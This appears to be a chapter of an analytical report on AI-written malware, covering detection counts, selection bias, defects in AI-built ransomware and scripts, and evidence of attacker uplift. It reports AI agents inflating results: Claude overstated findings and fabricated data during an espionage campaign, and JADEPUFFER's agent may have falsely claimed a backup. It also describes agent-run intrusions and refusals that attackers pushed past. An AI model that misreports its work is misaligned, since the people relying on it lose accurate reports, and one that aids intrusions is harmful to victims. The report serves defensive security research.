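Researchers needed an exposed server to establish how one toolkit was made, so counting AI-written malware requires a quicker test. Arctic Wolf wrote rules that search files for features its analysts associate with AI, and applied them to several collections of malware. Between February 2025 and February 2026, the rules matched 22,331 distinct files.

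Most matches are based on the weakest grade of evidence. Emojis in simple Windows scripts account for 30% of matches, emojis in other code for 9%, and scripts with more comments than code for 5%. Leftover AI markers and disclaimers, which are much stronger evidence, account for only 5%.

Some rules detect programs that use AI, even if a person wrote them without its help. About 8% of the matches are for programs that contact an AI service while they run, and 7% are for programs that contain a key to such a service.

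We can't tell how many of the 22,331 files are false alarms. One way to find out would be to check how often the same rules match malware from before 2022, when hardly any author could have used a capable language model. Arctic Wolf gives no such figure. Its analysts read 92 of the files by hand, but an error rate for those wouldn't apply to the rest, because the analysts chose them to cover different programming languages and unusual behaviour, and for distinctive marks that might help identify an author.

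The rules must also miss many AI-written files. For example, they would probably not match a compiled program like VoidLink if it contained none of the listed features. So the true number of AI-written files in these collections could be higher or lower than 22,331.

The monthly figures are also hard to interpret. Arctic Wolf links a surge in AI-assisted malware to DeepSeek's R1 model, released on 20 January 2025, but the count starts in February, so there is no earlier level for comparison. Matching files rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, then fluctuated between roughly 1,300 and 2,500 a month. The February 2026 figure was lower than that for March 2025. This looks more like a jump followed by a plateau than steady growth, and the jump may partly reflect how the researchers collected files in the first month.

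Arctic Wolf's total of over 22,000 files also doesn't show whether AI-written malware is common. At the 2024 rate of 450,000 new malicious programs a day, or about 164 million a year, those files would be about one in 7,000. The comparison is crude because Arctic Wolf searched only some collections and its rules work best on readable scripts, but without it readers could easily imagine a much larger share.

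Arctic Wolf could link only 1.4% of the files, or about 310, to known groups or targeted attacks. It attributes the overwhelming majority to "unknown or lower-skill actors", but a file's author isn't necessarily a beginner just because analysts can't connect the file to a known group.

### Unit 42's 12 of 405

Unit 42's count from August 2026 seems to point the other way. Its analysts collected 405 malware samples with some connection to AI and found only 12 (3%) on the machines of Palo Alto Networks customers. Kovacs's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* (2026) presented this as evidence about how often AI-written malware succeeds.

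Calculating a success rate, however, requires knowing how many attacks people attempted, and most of the 405 files were not attempts. Unit 42 says the largest category was code that people had published to demonstrate a technique, some of it with settings that could never have earned a criminal any money. Companies had submitted other samples to test their own defences. The count supports Unit 42's main point, that public collections make AI malware look more common in real attacks than it is, but it is poor evidence that AI-written malware fails when someone seriously tries to use it.

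The records from customers' machines cover only December 2024 to June 2025, ending five months before work on VoidLink began, so they can't include malware created after June 2025. Unit 42 doesn't say how many of the 405 samples were created after that date. As an illustration, if half were, the rate among the samples that could have appeared would be nearly 6%.

Both the 12 and the 405 include samples that merely borrowed an AI name. The most widespread of the 12, a malicious installer for an application called Recipe Lister, turned up at more than 50 organisations. Unit 42 treats it as an example of AI branding and gives no evidence that AI wrote it. Unit 42 included another of the 12, a file posing as part of a Chinese security product, because attackers had delivered it alongside AI-themed bait.

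Between January and early May 2026, Kaspersky (2026) counted more than 92,000 attacks that used malicious or unwanted software disguised as AI services. About half involved fake versions of ChatGPT. People could have written all of these programs without AI. A count of "AI malware" that includes them measures how popular AI products are with potential victims.

Unit 42's search method also misses one-off programs. Its analysts looked for each sample by its fingerprint, a value calculated from the exact contents of a file. Two files that differ even slightly have different fingerprints, so the search could find only exact copies of files already on the list. The script from the Huntress case was unique, according to SC Media. A search like Unit 42's would have found it only if someone had already collected that exact file. If attackers use AI to write a new program for each victim, this method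 will find almost none of them.

Most of the 12 samples also come from FunkSec, a gang that lasted only from December 2024 to mid-March 2025, according to The Record's *Decryptor released for FunkSec ransomware*. Unit 42's text mentions seven FunkSec variants, but its table lists eight. Eight is almost certainly right, because the other four malware families have one sample each and the total is 12.

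Check Point had already published all eight fingerprints in its FunkSec report of 10 January 2025. Its list had nine entries, and the antivirus maker Avast identifies the ninth as early source code. So Unit 42 found every finished program from Check Point's list on its own customers' machines. It found four of the other 397 samples, or about 1%.

This comparison is more informative than the overall 3%. That figure would have nearly doubled if Unit 42 had collected half as many demonstrations and test files, even with no change in what attackers were doing. All eight programs listed for a real gang that was trying to infect people turned up, but very little of the remaining collection did. One gang is not enough to establish a rate for criminals in general.

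FunkSec's victim counts are also weak evidence that it was very successful. Gen Digital, Avast's parent company, counted 113 victims on the site where the group threatened to publish stolen data. For December 2024 alone, Check Point counted more than 85 claimed victims, while the security company NCC Group counted 103 attacks. The victim lists come largely from the gang's own claims, and Check Point found that some of the data it claimed to have stolen came from older leaks.

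The Arctic Wolf and Unit 42 figures are compatible because they count different things. Arctic Wolf counted files that look AI-written, wherever they came from. Unit 42 counted exact copies of files with almost any link to AI, found on the machines of one company's customers over seven months. The share of attacks that involve AI-written malware can't be worked out from either figure.

### Why the known cases look careless

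Analysts can count only the cases they recognise, and they often recognise AI use from a mistake, such as leaving DeepSeek's citation markers in a program. Careless attackers will therefore make up a larger share of the known cases than of all attackers who use AI.

An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose that 40 of 100 AI-assisted operations are careless and 60 are careful, and that analysts recognise the use of AI in half of the careless ones but in only 5% of the careful ones.

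| Type of operation | Total | AI use recognised | AI use not recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Careful | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| All | 100 | 23 | 77 |

Analysts would then know of 23 cases, 20 of which (87%) would look careless. Anyone who studied only those cases would conclude that attackers who use AI are nearly always careless, although most of the attackers in this example are careful.

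More generally, let *c* be the true share of careless operations, *a* the chance that analysts recognise AI in a careless one and *b* the chance that they recognise it in a careful one. Then:

careless share of known cases = *ca* / (*ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the share of careless operations among known cases matches the true share on average. The distortion comes from the ratio between them, which is ten to one in the example. With the same ratio, 53% of the known cases would be careless even if only 10 of the 100 operations were. If analysts improved and recognised AI in 20% of careful operations, the careless share of known cases in the original example would fall from 87% to about 63%, still well above the true 40%.

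Nobody knows the real values of *a*, *b* or *c*. It seems very likely that *a* is larger than *b*, at least when analysts have only the code to go on. Check Point's March digest offers some support, since its analysts think more capable attackers leave far fewer traces on criminal forums. But the analysts can't have counted attackers they didn't see, so this is more of an informed guess than a measurement.

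Other filters may have the opposite effect. For example, programs too broken to run may be missing from the published cases. An AI company's records could also reveal a careful attacker whose finished program contains no trace of AI, if the company notices the requests. The published cases come from a mix of these sources, so no single correction would work for all of them.

VoidLink also shows that a careless operation can produce careful code. The code was good enough to pass for the work of an expert team, but the developer left the project's files on an open server, so VoidLink would belong with the 20 careless operations that analysts recognised. If Check Point had never found those files, VoidLink would be among the 77 operations in which nobody recognised AI, and the published analysis would probably still credit a team of experts.

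## Mistakes found in AI-written malicious code

The published cases show what mistakes in AI-written malware look like, but not how often they occur. Some may be new kinds of mistake. Others may be old errors that attackers now make more often, or that are made by people who couldn't have mounted the attack before. Errors of that last type are poor evidence against the claim that AI makes attackers more capable, because these people needed AI's help to get far enough to make them.

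### Ransomware that can't give the files back

The most damaging defects are in ransomware. In three recent cases, researchers concluded that the attackers couldn't restore their victims' files.

The evidence of AI involvement is strongest for JADEPUFFER, the security company Sysdig's name for an attacker who used an AI agent. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into one server, moved on to the victim's main database server and encrypted 1,342 configuration items. Sysdig captured more than 600 separate pieces of code from the operation, with running commentary on the reasons for each step. When a login failed, the agent found the cause and fixed it in 31 seconds. But the program that encrypted the data printed its key once and never saved or sent it, so Clark concluded that the victim couldn't recover the data even by paying.

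A copy of the key could survive in the operator's session log, since the agent must have read its programs' output to correct its errors. But the key would not restore the entire databases that the agent also deleted, and Clark found no evidence that the agent had copied them first.

Aaron Walton of the security company Expel thinks a person was still directing the agent, and that the missing keys make this person look unskilled (Scholes, 2026, *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)*). The AI and this person could both be at fault, if the agent wrote a faulty program and nobody who understood ransomware checked it.

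VECT, ransomware that a criminal group offers to other criminals, has a similar defect. According to Check Point Research's *VECT* (2026), the program encrypts four pieces of any file larger than 128 KB, then discards information needed to restore three of them, so nobody, including the gang, can recover those three pieces.

Check Point writes that this destroys the first three-quarters of every large file, but its own technical breakdown implies a smaller loss. Each of the three lost pieces is at most 32 KB, so the permanent loss is at most 96 KB. That is about three-quarters of a file just over the limit, but less than 1% of a 10 MB file. A small loss can still make a file unusable, particularly since one of the lost pieces is at the beginning, where many formats store the information needed to open the rest. Even so, some of the data in a large database may be recoverable.

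AI's role in VECT is doubtful. Check Point suggests it only as a possible explanation for an unusual list of countries where the malware won't run, and says the gang may instead have reused old code. Its analysts don't blame AI for the defect that destroys files. They also found speed settings that had no effect and checks for analysts' tools that the program never ran. They concluded that the developers knew what professional ransomware should contain but struggled to build it. A beginner with an AI model might produce such code, but so might a beginner without one, and even the Morris worm, which predates these models, contained code that never ran.

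The evidence that AI contributed to a mistake in Sicarii, another ransomware program, is also weak. Computer Weekly reports that Sicarii creates a new key each time it runs and then discards the part needed for recovery. Halcyon, an anti-ransomware company, assessed with "moderate confidence" that the developers "may have used" AI tools, which could have contributed to the error.

Victims bear most of the harm from these defects. Researchers could build free recovery tools for some older ransomware, but they can't when the program discards the key. The gang can keep collecting ransoms until the defect becomes widely known. VECT's ransom note offers to decrypt up to four small files as proof. If those files are under 128 KB, the test will work, and the victim may pay before discovering that the larger files are permanently damaged. Public warnings cost the attackers some ransom income, and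 Halcyon has told victims not to pay a Sicarii ransom at all, but a business without backups loses its files whether or not it pays.

Ransomware developers mishandled keys long before they had AI, so the error is old, but its outcome here is worse. In the best-documented case, the error also didn't last. On 20 July 2026, less than three weeks after Sysdig's first report, *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) described a second attack with the same contact address. This time the ransomware was a compiled program that stored its keys in a form the operator could recover. Clark doesn't establish whether the agent wrote the new program or the operator got it elsewhere.

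### Programs that don't match their descriptions

According to Coker, Larson told the Dublin conference that Proofpoint often finds malware that doesn't work, or whose comments describe something completely different from what the code does. She gave no figures, but IBM's researchers have published a detailed example.

IBM X-Force's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes a script that the company found on a server during a ransomware attack in early 2026. A comment in the script called it "polymorphic", meaning that it changes its own code to avoid recognition, but the script couldn't do this. It also contained an unused function. IBM called the script "mediocre at best" and suspected that a less advanced model had written it.

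Yet Slopoly worked. It fetched and ran commands, and it kept Hive0163, an established extortion group, connected to the server for more than a week. A false comment doesn't affect how a program runs, so it harms the attacker only if it misleads them. The comment could have led the group to rely on an ability that Slopoly lacked, but IBM reports no sign of this. The group installed Slopoly late in the attack, when it already had other backdoors, and IBM thinks the group was testing it.

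People also exaggerate what their malware can do. VECT's gang advertised the wrong encryption method for its own program, and several security researchers apparently believed it. Ordinary programmers, too, change their code and forget to update the comments. If Larson is right that such mismatches occur "frequently" in AI-written malware, AI has probably made an old problem more common, though she has published no count from before AI to compare.

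The placeholder in the network-mapping script is another piece of text that nobody corrected. Huntress' *Analyzing AI-Augmented Network Enumeration* shows that the script had five ways to find the server that manages an organisation's accounts, and the fifth used a name that the AI model had supplied as an example. The script would use that name only if the other four methods failed, so the defect probably made no difference. About half an hour after running the script, the attacker brought in a tool for copying data out, and then went back to look for more.

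The security company McAfee found a similar leftover in one campaign's scripts, where a comment referred to downloading a file from "your GitHub URL", according to VPN Central's *‘Vibe-coded’ malware campaign uses fake tools, CDNs, and file hosts*. McAfee saw the campaign mining cryptocurrency despite the leftover. Leaving example text in copied code is an old error, but attackers may well make it more often because AI gives them much more code to copy.

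Neither leftover harmed the attackers much. Both are good evidence that AI wrote the code, but a sign of AI use is a mistake only if the attacker meant to hide that use or if the sign helps someone catch them.

### Traces and noise

Explanatory comments can do attackers more harm when the code is meant to deceive. Google found such comments in CANFAIL, malware that attackers with suspected links to Russia used against Ukrainian organisations. Some of CANFAIL's code did nothing, probably because the attackers had asked a model for filler to disguise the malicious part. But comments in the source code identified the unused blocks, a mistake that exposed what the filler was meant to hide.

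Labeling decoy code as a decoy is the best candidate for a new kind of OPSEC failure. A person who writes decoy code knows why it is there and has little reason to label it, but a model that explains its code by default may add a comment that reveals the decoy.

LONGSTREAM, another program that attackers used against Ukrainian organisations, had filler that was easy to spot because it checked the computer's daylight saving status 32 times. This mistake seems less new, since a person padding a program by copying and pasting could make it too. Google doesn't report that either mistake led anyone to discover an attack.

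The clearest example of an experienced group whose work got worse after it adopted AI is TA4903, which Larson described. The group runs phishing and email fraud against businesses and used to impersonate US government bodies convincingly. Now its emails often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some have no text at all. It also builds most of its phishing websites with AI coding tools, and the sites tend to share the same simple layout and colours, which makes them easier for targets to recognise. Blank emails and repetitive websites are not new in phishing, but this group apparently didn't produce them before.

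Larson also argued that flawless grammar can make a message less believable, because real people make mistakes. This is more speculative. Someone might be suspicious of a perfectly written email from a colleague, but they would expect one from a government department, which TA4903 has usually pretended to be.

There are fewer published examples of noisy behaviour. Huntress called the network-mapping script "noisy" because it collected as much as it could and made no attempt to hide its activity. It also produced a formatted web page summarising the theft, which Huntress suspects the model added unprompted. But the attacker seems to have preferred speed to stealth, and noise may not be a mistake for someone who plans to finish before anyone reacts. Larson gave a clearer example, an AI-written version of the BlueMoon set of browser exploits that often misbehaved and made attacks easy to identify.

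### An agent that exaggerated its results

The mistake least like anything in human-written malware is an AI agent misreporting its own results. In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude claimed to have obtained login details that didn't work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

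A conventional program that fails will usually stop or return nothing rather than give its user a plausible report of success. False reports are therefore new for an attack tool, though a junior member of a criminal group can also exaggerate, and FunkSec presented data from older leaks as its own thefts.

It is unclear how much work it took the attackers to check Claude's results. Anthropic calls the false results an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks and says they required careful validation. But in its two worked examples, the operators spent 2 to 10 minutes reviewing one to four hours of Claude's work, and 5 to 20 minutes reviewing two to six hours. Either the checks were fairly light, or the examples leave out time that the operators spent on false leads. The false results didn't make the whole campaign fail, since Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

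JADEPUFFER's agent may also have made false claims. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the databases it was about to delete, but Clark couldn't confirm this. The Bitcoin address in its ransom note appears as the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. The address belongs to a working wallet with 737 transactions, so the operator may have supplied it, but Clark couldn't rule out that the agent had reproduced it from its training data. In that case, any ransom would have gone to a stranger.

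A useless payment address can be deliberate. Some of the demonstration ransomware in Unit 42's collection asked for payment to an address from Bitcoin's first block, where nobody can recover the money, because its developers never expected to be paid.

### Why these errors happen

Most of the errors that reached victims didn't show when the program ran. JADEPUFFER's agent could fix its failed login quickly because the failure was immediate and obvious, but losing the key produced no error message, and the consequences would appear only when somebody tried to decrypt the data. VECT's defect stays hidden in the same way. The placeholder was in a step that the script probably never reached, and comments don't affect how a program runs.

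This is partly because programs that crash straight away rarely reach a victim. Errors in human-written code can stay hidden too, but AI models tend to write code in ways that make hidden errors more likely.

One mistake is using names that look plausible but don't exist. A language model writes code by predicting what is likely to come next, so it can invent a name that fits. Researchers have measured this with packages, which are ready-made pieces of software that programmers download and build on. Tom's Guide's *Slopsquatting* reports a test of 16 models used for writing code, which invented 205,474 different package names. That total is hard to interpret without knowing how much code the models wrote, but the worst model, CodeLlama 7B, invented packages 25% of the time.

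Trend Micro's *Slopsquatting* describes how criminals can exploit these invented package names by publishing malware under one of them and waiting for a developer to install it. A malware author who vibe-codes runs the same risk. But if nobody has published a package under the name, the installation fails, and the author will probably notice. The invented severity score in the zero-day script Google described could go uncorrected because the attack didn't depend on it.

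Models also tend to explain their code in comments, and the comments may describe what the user asked for instead of what the code does. The model writes both from the same request and doesn't necessarily check that they match. If the group asked for polymorphic malware, this would explain why Slopoly's comments described it as polymorphic, but that is a guess because IBM never saw the prompts.

Malware also has to run on computers that its author may never have seen. Tests by the security company Netskope suggest how much this matters. Its researchers had two older models, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, write programs to detect whether they were running on a virtual machine, a simulated computer of the kind analysts use to study malware. ThreatCluster's *LLM-generated malware is improving, but don't expect autonomous attacks tomorrow* gives the number of correct results in 20 attempts:

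| Environment | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Common virtual machine (VMware) | 12 (60%) | 10 (50%) |
| Amazon cloud desktop | 2 (10%) | 3 (15%) |
| Physical computer | 18 (90%) | 18 (90%) |

The last row makes the models look better than they were, because even a useless program that always answered "not a virtual machine" would score 100% on a physical computer. On the virtual machines, the programs were right about half the time in the common setup and much less often in the Amazon one. Netskope's *The Future of Malware is LLM-powered* concluded that relying on a model for this task was "operationally ineffective".

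Some attackers do test their code. The security company Sophos found partly AI-written scripts on an attacker's device and traced them to a collection of tools that included a lab for repeatedly testing malware against three companies' security products. Even the attacker in the Huntress case probably did some testing. Huntress took the words "FULLY FIXED" in the script's title to mean that the attacker had run earlier versions and pasted the errors back into the chat. That method can fix errors that produce a message, which may be why the errors left in the script produced none.

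Users who can't read code won't notice what the tests miss, and skilled users also miss things when they don't look. *VibeGuard* (2026) examines an accident at Anthropic that exposed about 512,000 lines of Claude Code's source code on 31 March 2026. The tool was largely vibe-coded, and the leak came from a misconfigured packaging rule, not an error in the program's logic. AI may not have written that rule, and people made this sort of mistake long before vibe coding. Still, the leak happened at a leading AI company, so the problem isn't limited to beginners.

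### What better models fix

Newer models seem to write working code more often. Red Hot Cyber reports that in Netskope's preliminary tests, GPT-5's code was significantly more reliable than that of the two older models. OpenAI has released stronger models since then, so the scores in the table are a poor guide to what AI can do now. TrendAI's *Slopsquatting* adds that advanced coding agents use extra reasoning and outside tools to catch invented packages before they enter the code.

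Errors that leave the program working seem less likely to become rarer. Explanatory comments, for example, are useful in ordinary software, so AI companies have little reason to remove them. It is unclear whether newer agents exaggerate less than Claude did in 2025, which matters more for attackers who give agents a lot of freedom.

Attackers also don't always use the best model. Netskope found that with GPT-5, the main difficulty shifted from getting working code to getting past the model's safeguards. IBM expects most attackers to rely on free and anonymous services or models they run themselves. Tom's Guide reports that smaller open models, which people can run on their own computers, make up the most package names. So some mistakes in AI-written malware may exist because stronger models refused to help.

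### Does AI add mistakes?

The answer depends on whether the same attacker, without AI, would have written a better program, a worse one or none at all.

AI can add mistakes to an attacker's malware and still make the attacker more productive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attacker writes four programs a year without AI, and one has a serious defect. With AI, the same attacker writes 20, and ten have one. The defect rate doubles from 25% to 50%, but the number of working programs rises from three to ten.

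The TA4903 case comes closest to a real comparison, because Larson could look at the same group's emails before and after it adopted AI, and she found that they had got worse. But Coker's account of her talk doesn't include how many emails the group sends now or how many people fall for them. If AI lets the group send ten times as many, the group could be earning more even though the emails are worse. The emails may also have got worse because the group changed its staff rather than because of AI.

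Hive0163 used both Slopoly and another backdoor, InterlockRAT, on the same victim. Slopoly was the cruder of the two, so by that comparison AI lowered the quality of the group's tools. But the group used Slopoly in addition to its other tools, which gave it one more way to reach the server, probably with very little work. That was a gain unless it made discovery more likely.

The attacker in the Huntress case could probably have mapped the network without AI by using a ready-made tool, since they used a known tool later in the same attack to search for shared files. A ready-made tool wouldn't have contained a placeholder, but Huntress points out that security products recognise the popular ones instantly.

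When someone couldn't have written any malware alone, AI adds every error in their program, because the program wouldn't exist without it. JADEPUFFER's operator may be such a person. If Walton is right about the operator's lack of skill, well-made ransomware was not a realistic alternative. Without AI, the operator might not have attacked at all, and the victim would still have its databases. Or the operator might have used ransomware from another criminal group. VECT's gang, for example, promised every registered member of a criminal forum access to its ransomware, which also destroys files.

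## Whether AI makes attackers more capable

Uplift is the difference between what an attacker can do with AI and what the same attacker could do without it. For JADEPUFFER's operator, the question is whether they could have attacked anyone without AI. Investigators can observe only the attack that happened, so they have to estimate what would have happened without AI from the attacker's earlier work, similar attackers who didn't use AI, or an experiment.

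Other comparisons are easier to make but don't measure uplift. If AI-written ransomware is worse than the best human-written ransomware, AI hasn't made its users the best developers, but it may still have greatly helped someone who couldn't write any ransomware. Uplift also includes only what AI adds to the other help available, because an attacker without AI can copy leaked code, buy a kit or join a gang that supplies one.

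### Why worse attacks can do more harm

A rough formula for the harm that attackers cause has four factors:

expected harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

If AI helps novices, there will be more attackers. If it helps experts, they may get into networks they otherwise couldn't, or do more damage inside. It might also just let the same people work faster and make more attempts.

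Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100 attackers make 10 attempts each, 10% of the attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $50,000. The expected harm is $5 million. If AI lets each attacker make ten times as many attempts but halves the success rate because the attacks are sloppier, 5% of 10,000 attempts succeed and the expected harm rises to $25 million. The success rate would have to fall to 1% to cancel out the extra attempts.

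So Selena Larson could be right that AI has made many attacks less effective, and total harm could still be rising because, as she accepts, AI has increased the speed and scale of campaigns. The disagreement is partly about whether to look at how effective the attacks are or at their speed and scale.

The formula treats all attackers as alike, which is misleading if AI brings in new ones. Suppose AI doesn't change the work of the same 100 experienced attackers, whose 1,000 attempts produce 100 successes, but brings in 900 novices, who also make 10 attempts each and succeed 1% of the time. The novices add 90 successes. The average success rate drops from 10% to 1.9%, even though nobody has become worse at attacking, and an analyst who examined a random sample of attacks would mostly see botched ones. But the number of successful attacks nearly doubles, from 100 to 190.

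The factors also affect one another. A wave of attacks may use up the easy targets or push victims to improve their defences, so ten times as many attempts could easily do much less than ten times the harm.

Most tests of AI models measure something close to the third factor, the chance of success. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don’t Capture Real-World Risk* that an assessment also has to consider whether attackers adopt the models and how much harm their use could do. The models they examined as cybersecurity assistants complied with most requests but were only moderately accurate.

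### Novices

In August 2025, Anthropic made one of the strongest public claims that AI makes attackers more capable. It reported that a person with little skill had used Claude to develop ransomware and sell it to other criminals. Anthropic concluded that the seller couldn't have built the essential parts of the program without Claude.

Anthropic could read the seller's requests, so it could judge the seller's skill better than any outsider. But the requests don't necessarily show what the seller couldn't do, since a competent programmer might ask for the same help to save time. Even a seller who couldn't write ransomware could perhaps have adapted someone else's, because the source code of hundreds of malware projects has leaked.

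Sceptics answered such claims in Ars Technica's *5 AI-developed malware families analyzed by Google fail to work* (November 2025). According to the headline, the five programs are also easy to detect, and according to the summary, the results "fail to impress" despite the hype.

This is a good reply to the view that AI had given criminals superior malware by late 2025, but a weaker one to Anthropic's claim. The five families came from Google's research, and the seller's ransomware was a different product. More importantly, a poor program can still be one its maker couldn't have produced alone. Seeing what the seller had written before using Claude would help settle whether they depended on it. Knowing whether the buyers ever infected anyone would help settle how much this mattered.

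An experiment can measure how much AI helps by giving it to some people and withholding it from others. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run at the research organisation RAND between September 2025 and January 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned it. The researchers randomly gave half of 157 participants access to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone then worked on hacking challenges, including three that covered an attack from start to finish.

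Random assignment improved on some earlier work. For *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), Meta gave 62 of its employees an hour to work on hacking challenges with a search engine, then an hour on different challenges with a search engine and its Llama 3 model. Because everyone used the model second, the effect of practice in the first hour could be mistaken for help from the model, and tiredness could hide any help the model gave.

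RAND's researchers found little clear improvement from using AI. For the three complete attacks, most of the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among participants with a technical background. Almost nobody completed the two harder attacks, with or without AI.

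That last result is only partly reassuring, because nearly everyone in both groups failed. Such a trial can show that the models weren't enough for these people in the time they had, but it can't detect smaller kinds of help.

The 18-point gap is also hard to interpret. If half the participants were novices, about 39 of them would have had AI and 39 would not. With groups that small, chance alone can produce a gap of about 20 points, so the trial is consistent with AI helping novices a lot on the easiest attack or hardly at all.

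Where AI did seem to help novices, it helped most with the first questions of each attack. The researchers call this "onboarding", meaning that people learned enough from the model, or got enough encouragement from it, to keep going. If that is right, the 2025 models may have mainly affected how many people attempt attacks.

Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, compared with 1.4 times for technical participants. These differences weren't significant either, and they leave out everyone who gave up. Refusals also slowed people down. Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those (about a fifth of everyone with AI) had to follow up three or more times.

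The trial was already out of date when RAND published it in May 2026. A month later, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* that Anthropic's Claude Code, running Sonnet and Opus 4.6, had solved all the same challenges in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total. The researchers gave it simple instructions that contained no real security knowledge, and stepped in only when processes froze.

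The people in the trial used AI as a chatbot, and almost none of them could finish the harder challenges in the eight hours they had. An agent that does the work itself removes many of the obstacles they faced, such as having to understand the model's advice and carry it out correctly. Sperisen and colleagues conclude that anyone who can install Claude Code now has abilities that were out of reach for non-experts in 2025.

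However, no novices took part in this retest, and researchers who know the challenges well may notice a frozen process sooner than a beginner would. In one case, an agent also saved time by using progress that a different model had left on the target. These objections are fairly small when the gap is between almost nobody succeeding and every challenge being solved.

A bigger limitation is that the targets were vulnerable by design and nobody was defending them. Sperisen and colleagues say that such challenges may soon be too easy to be informative and that future tests need active defenders. They add that testing attack alone ignores any help AI gives defenders. Their result supports the conclusion that novices with agents can probably break into many systems whose owners haven't fixed known flaws, and such systems are common.

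### Experts

Experts gain less from AI because they already know much of what it can tell them. According to Expel's *AI malware*, Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, found that AI might let him do his existing work "a little bit faster" but gave him no technique he couldn't have found on his own. Expel concludes that AI makes mediocre malware faster to produce, but that "mediocre malware is still mediocre". Faster production still helps attackers who can use more malware.

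Results from a hacking contest suggest the opposite of RAND's trial. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) covers 1,078 teams in a three-day event held by the training company Hack The Box. Of these teams, 120 used AI agents. Experienced teams that used agents were considerably more productive than those that didn't, but less skilled teams that used them did worse.

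The headline is too strong because the agents were not assigned at random. Weak teams, which would have done badly anyway, may have been more likely to choose an agent. Agents of the time may also have needed a supervisor competent enough to tell when they were wasting hours on a dead end. RAND's novices had chatbots, which can explain things to a beginner but leave the beginner in control. Both results could be right for the tools tested, and better agents presumably need less supervision.

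The best recent case involving skilled attackers is BlueMoon, a kit for breaking into computers through their web browsers. Proofpoint's *Once in a BlueMoon* describes how four espionage groups started using it within days of one another. TA412, a group aligned with the Chinese state, was first, on 28 August 2026. A second China-aligned group began using it against American aerospace companies on 2 September.

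Proofpoint found several signs that AI had helped write BlueMoon. The code kept unusually detailed logs, and its comments recorded successive rounds of debugging. One comment referred to a handover document of the kind AI agents often write so that the next session can continue the work. But Proofpoint concluded that none of these signs was proof on its own.

All versions of the kit almost certainly came from one source, so the four groups got it ready-made, though nobody knows how. If AI helped anyone, it helped the kit's developer. The kit's quick spread isn't evidence that AI made attackers more capable, since criminals were buying exploit kits from each other long before language models.

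It may have helped that developer to be quick. The browser's programmers had published fixes for two of the flaws, but ordinary users hadn't received them yet. Proofpoint thinks the developer probably worked backwards from these fixes. One of them became public on 7 August. TA412 was already using the kit three weeks later, before that fix started to reach ordinary users on 3 September.

Three weeks is fast, but skilled people were turning published fixes into exploits before AI could help them. A third part of the kit, which attacked Windows, apparently dated from 2025, and Proofpoint thinks the developer reused it.

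Two months later, Larson told the Dublin conference about BlueMoon's flaws and noise. Coker's account of her talk differs from Proofpoint's own report by presenting AI authorship as a fact, where the report has only indications, and by placing all three flaws in Chrome, although one was in Windows. So the certainty about AI authorship may be Coker's rather than Larson's.

Both accounts describe the kit as crude. In its written report, Proofpoint says that the Windows part worked only on older versions, which left fewer possible victims, and that the kit's standard behaviour gave security products several chances to detect it. Proofpoint took this as a sign of a rushed job. But it also suggested that BlueMoon may reflect a "falling cost and barrier to entry" for such exploits, because AI agents increasingly help attackers develop them. Larson used the same kit as an example of AI making attacks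 worse.

Whether BlueMoon is worse depends on what its developer would have made without AI. The fix was public for less than four weeks before its release. A flawed kit ready in August could be more useful to a spy than a polished one in October, when many more browsers would have had the fix. AI made the developer more capable if it was the reason the kit was ready in time, even with the flaws it added. Otherwise, AI may have added little except flaws. Proofpoint's evidence isn't enough to tell whether the developer needed AI to finish in time.

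VoidLink's developer apparently had a working toolkit after about a week, and the criminals in Google's zero-day case had an exploit for a flaw that nobody had fixed. Both results are impressive, but here too there is no public record of how the same people performed before they had AI.

### The Seoul case: the same attacker before and after

On 26 October 2026, South Korean police announced that they had caught a ring of seven people who allegedly broke into more than 90 organisations and stole 8.2 million personal and internal records (The Korea Times, *Cybercrime ring busted over AI-powered data theft targeting hospitals, businesses*, 2026). The police suspect that the ring used AI to break into 60 of the organisations.

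The break-ins started in September 2025 and lasted about 13 months. The alleged ringleader, a 32-year-old man, began to rely on AI at the end of August 2026. *南韓首偵AI輔助駭客案 七人遭捕竊逾800萬筆個資* (何, 2026) dates the 60 AI-assisted break-ins to between 31 August and 13 October, a period of 44 days. That leaves about 30 organisations for the previous 12 months.

| Period | Length | Organisations breached | Rate per 30 days |
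|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | about 364 days | about 30 | 2.5 |
| With AI | 44 days | 60 | 41 |

The ring went from breaking into one organisation every 12 days to one every 18 hours, about 16 times as often. The earlier rate is approximate, because the police said "more than 90" and gave only the month when the break-ins began. If the total was 99 and the first break-in was at the end of September 2025, the increase would be about 12 times, which is still very large.

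It is hard to believe that the police missed enough of the earlier break-ins to explain the whole increase. The hacking records they analysed to identify the ringleader may well be more complete for recent break-ins. But for the rate to have been the same throughout, the ring would have needed almost 500 victims in the first year, and the police found 30.

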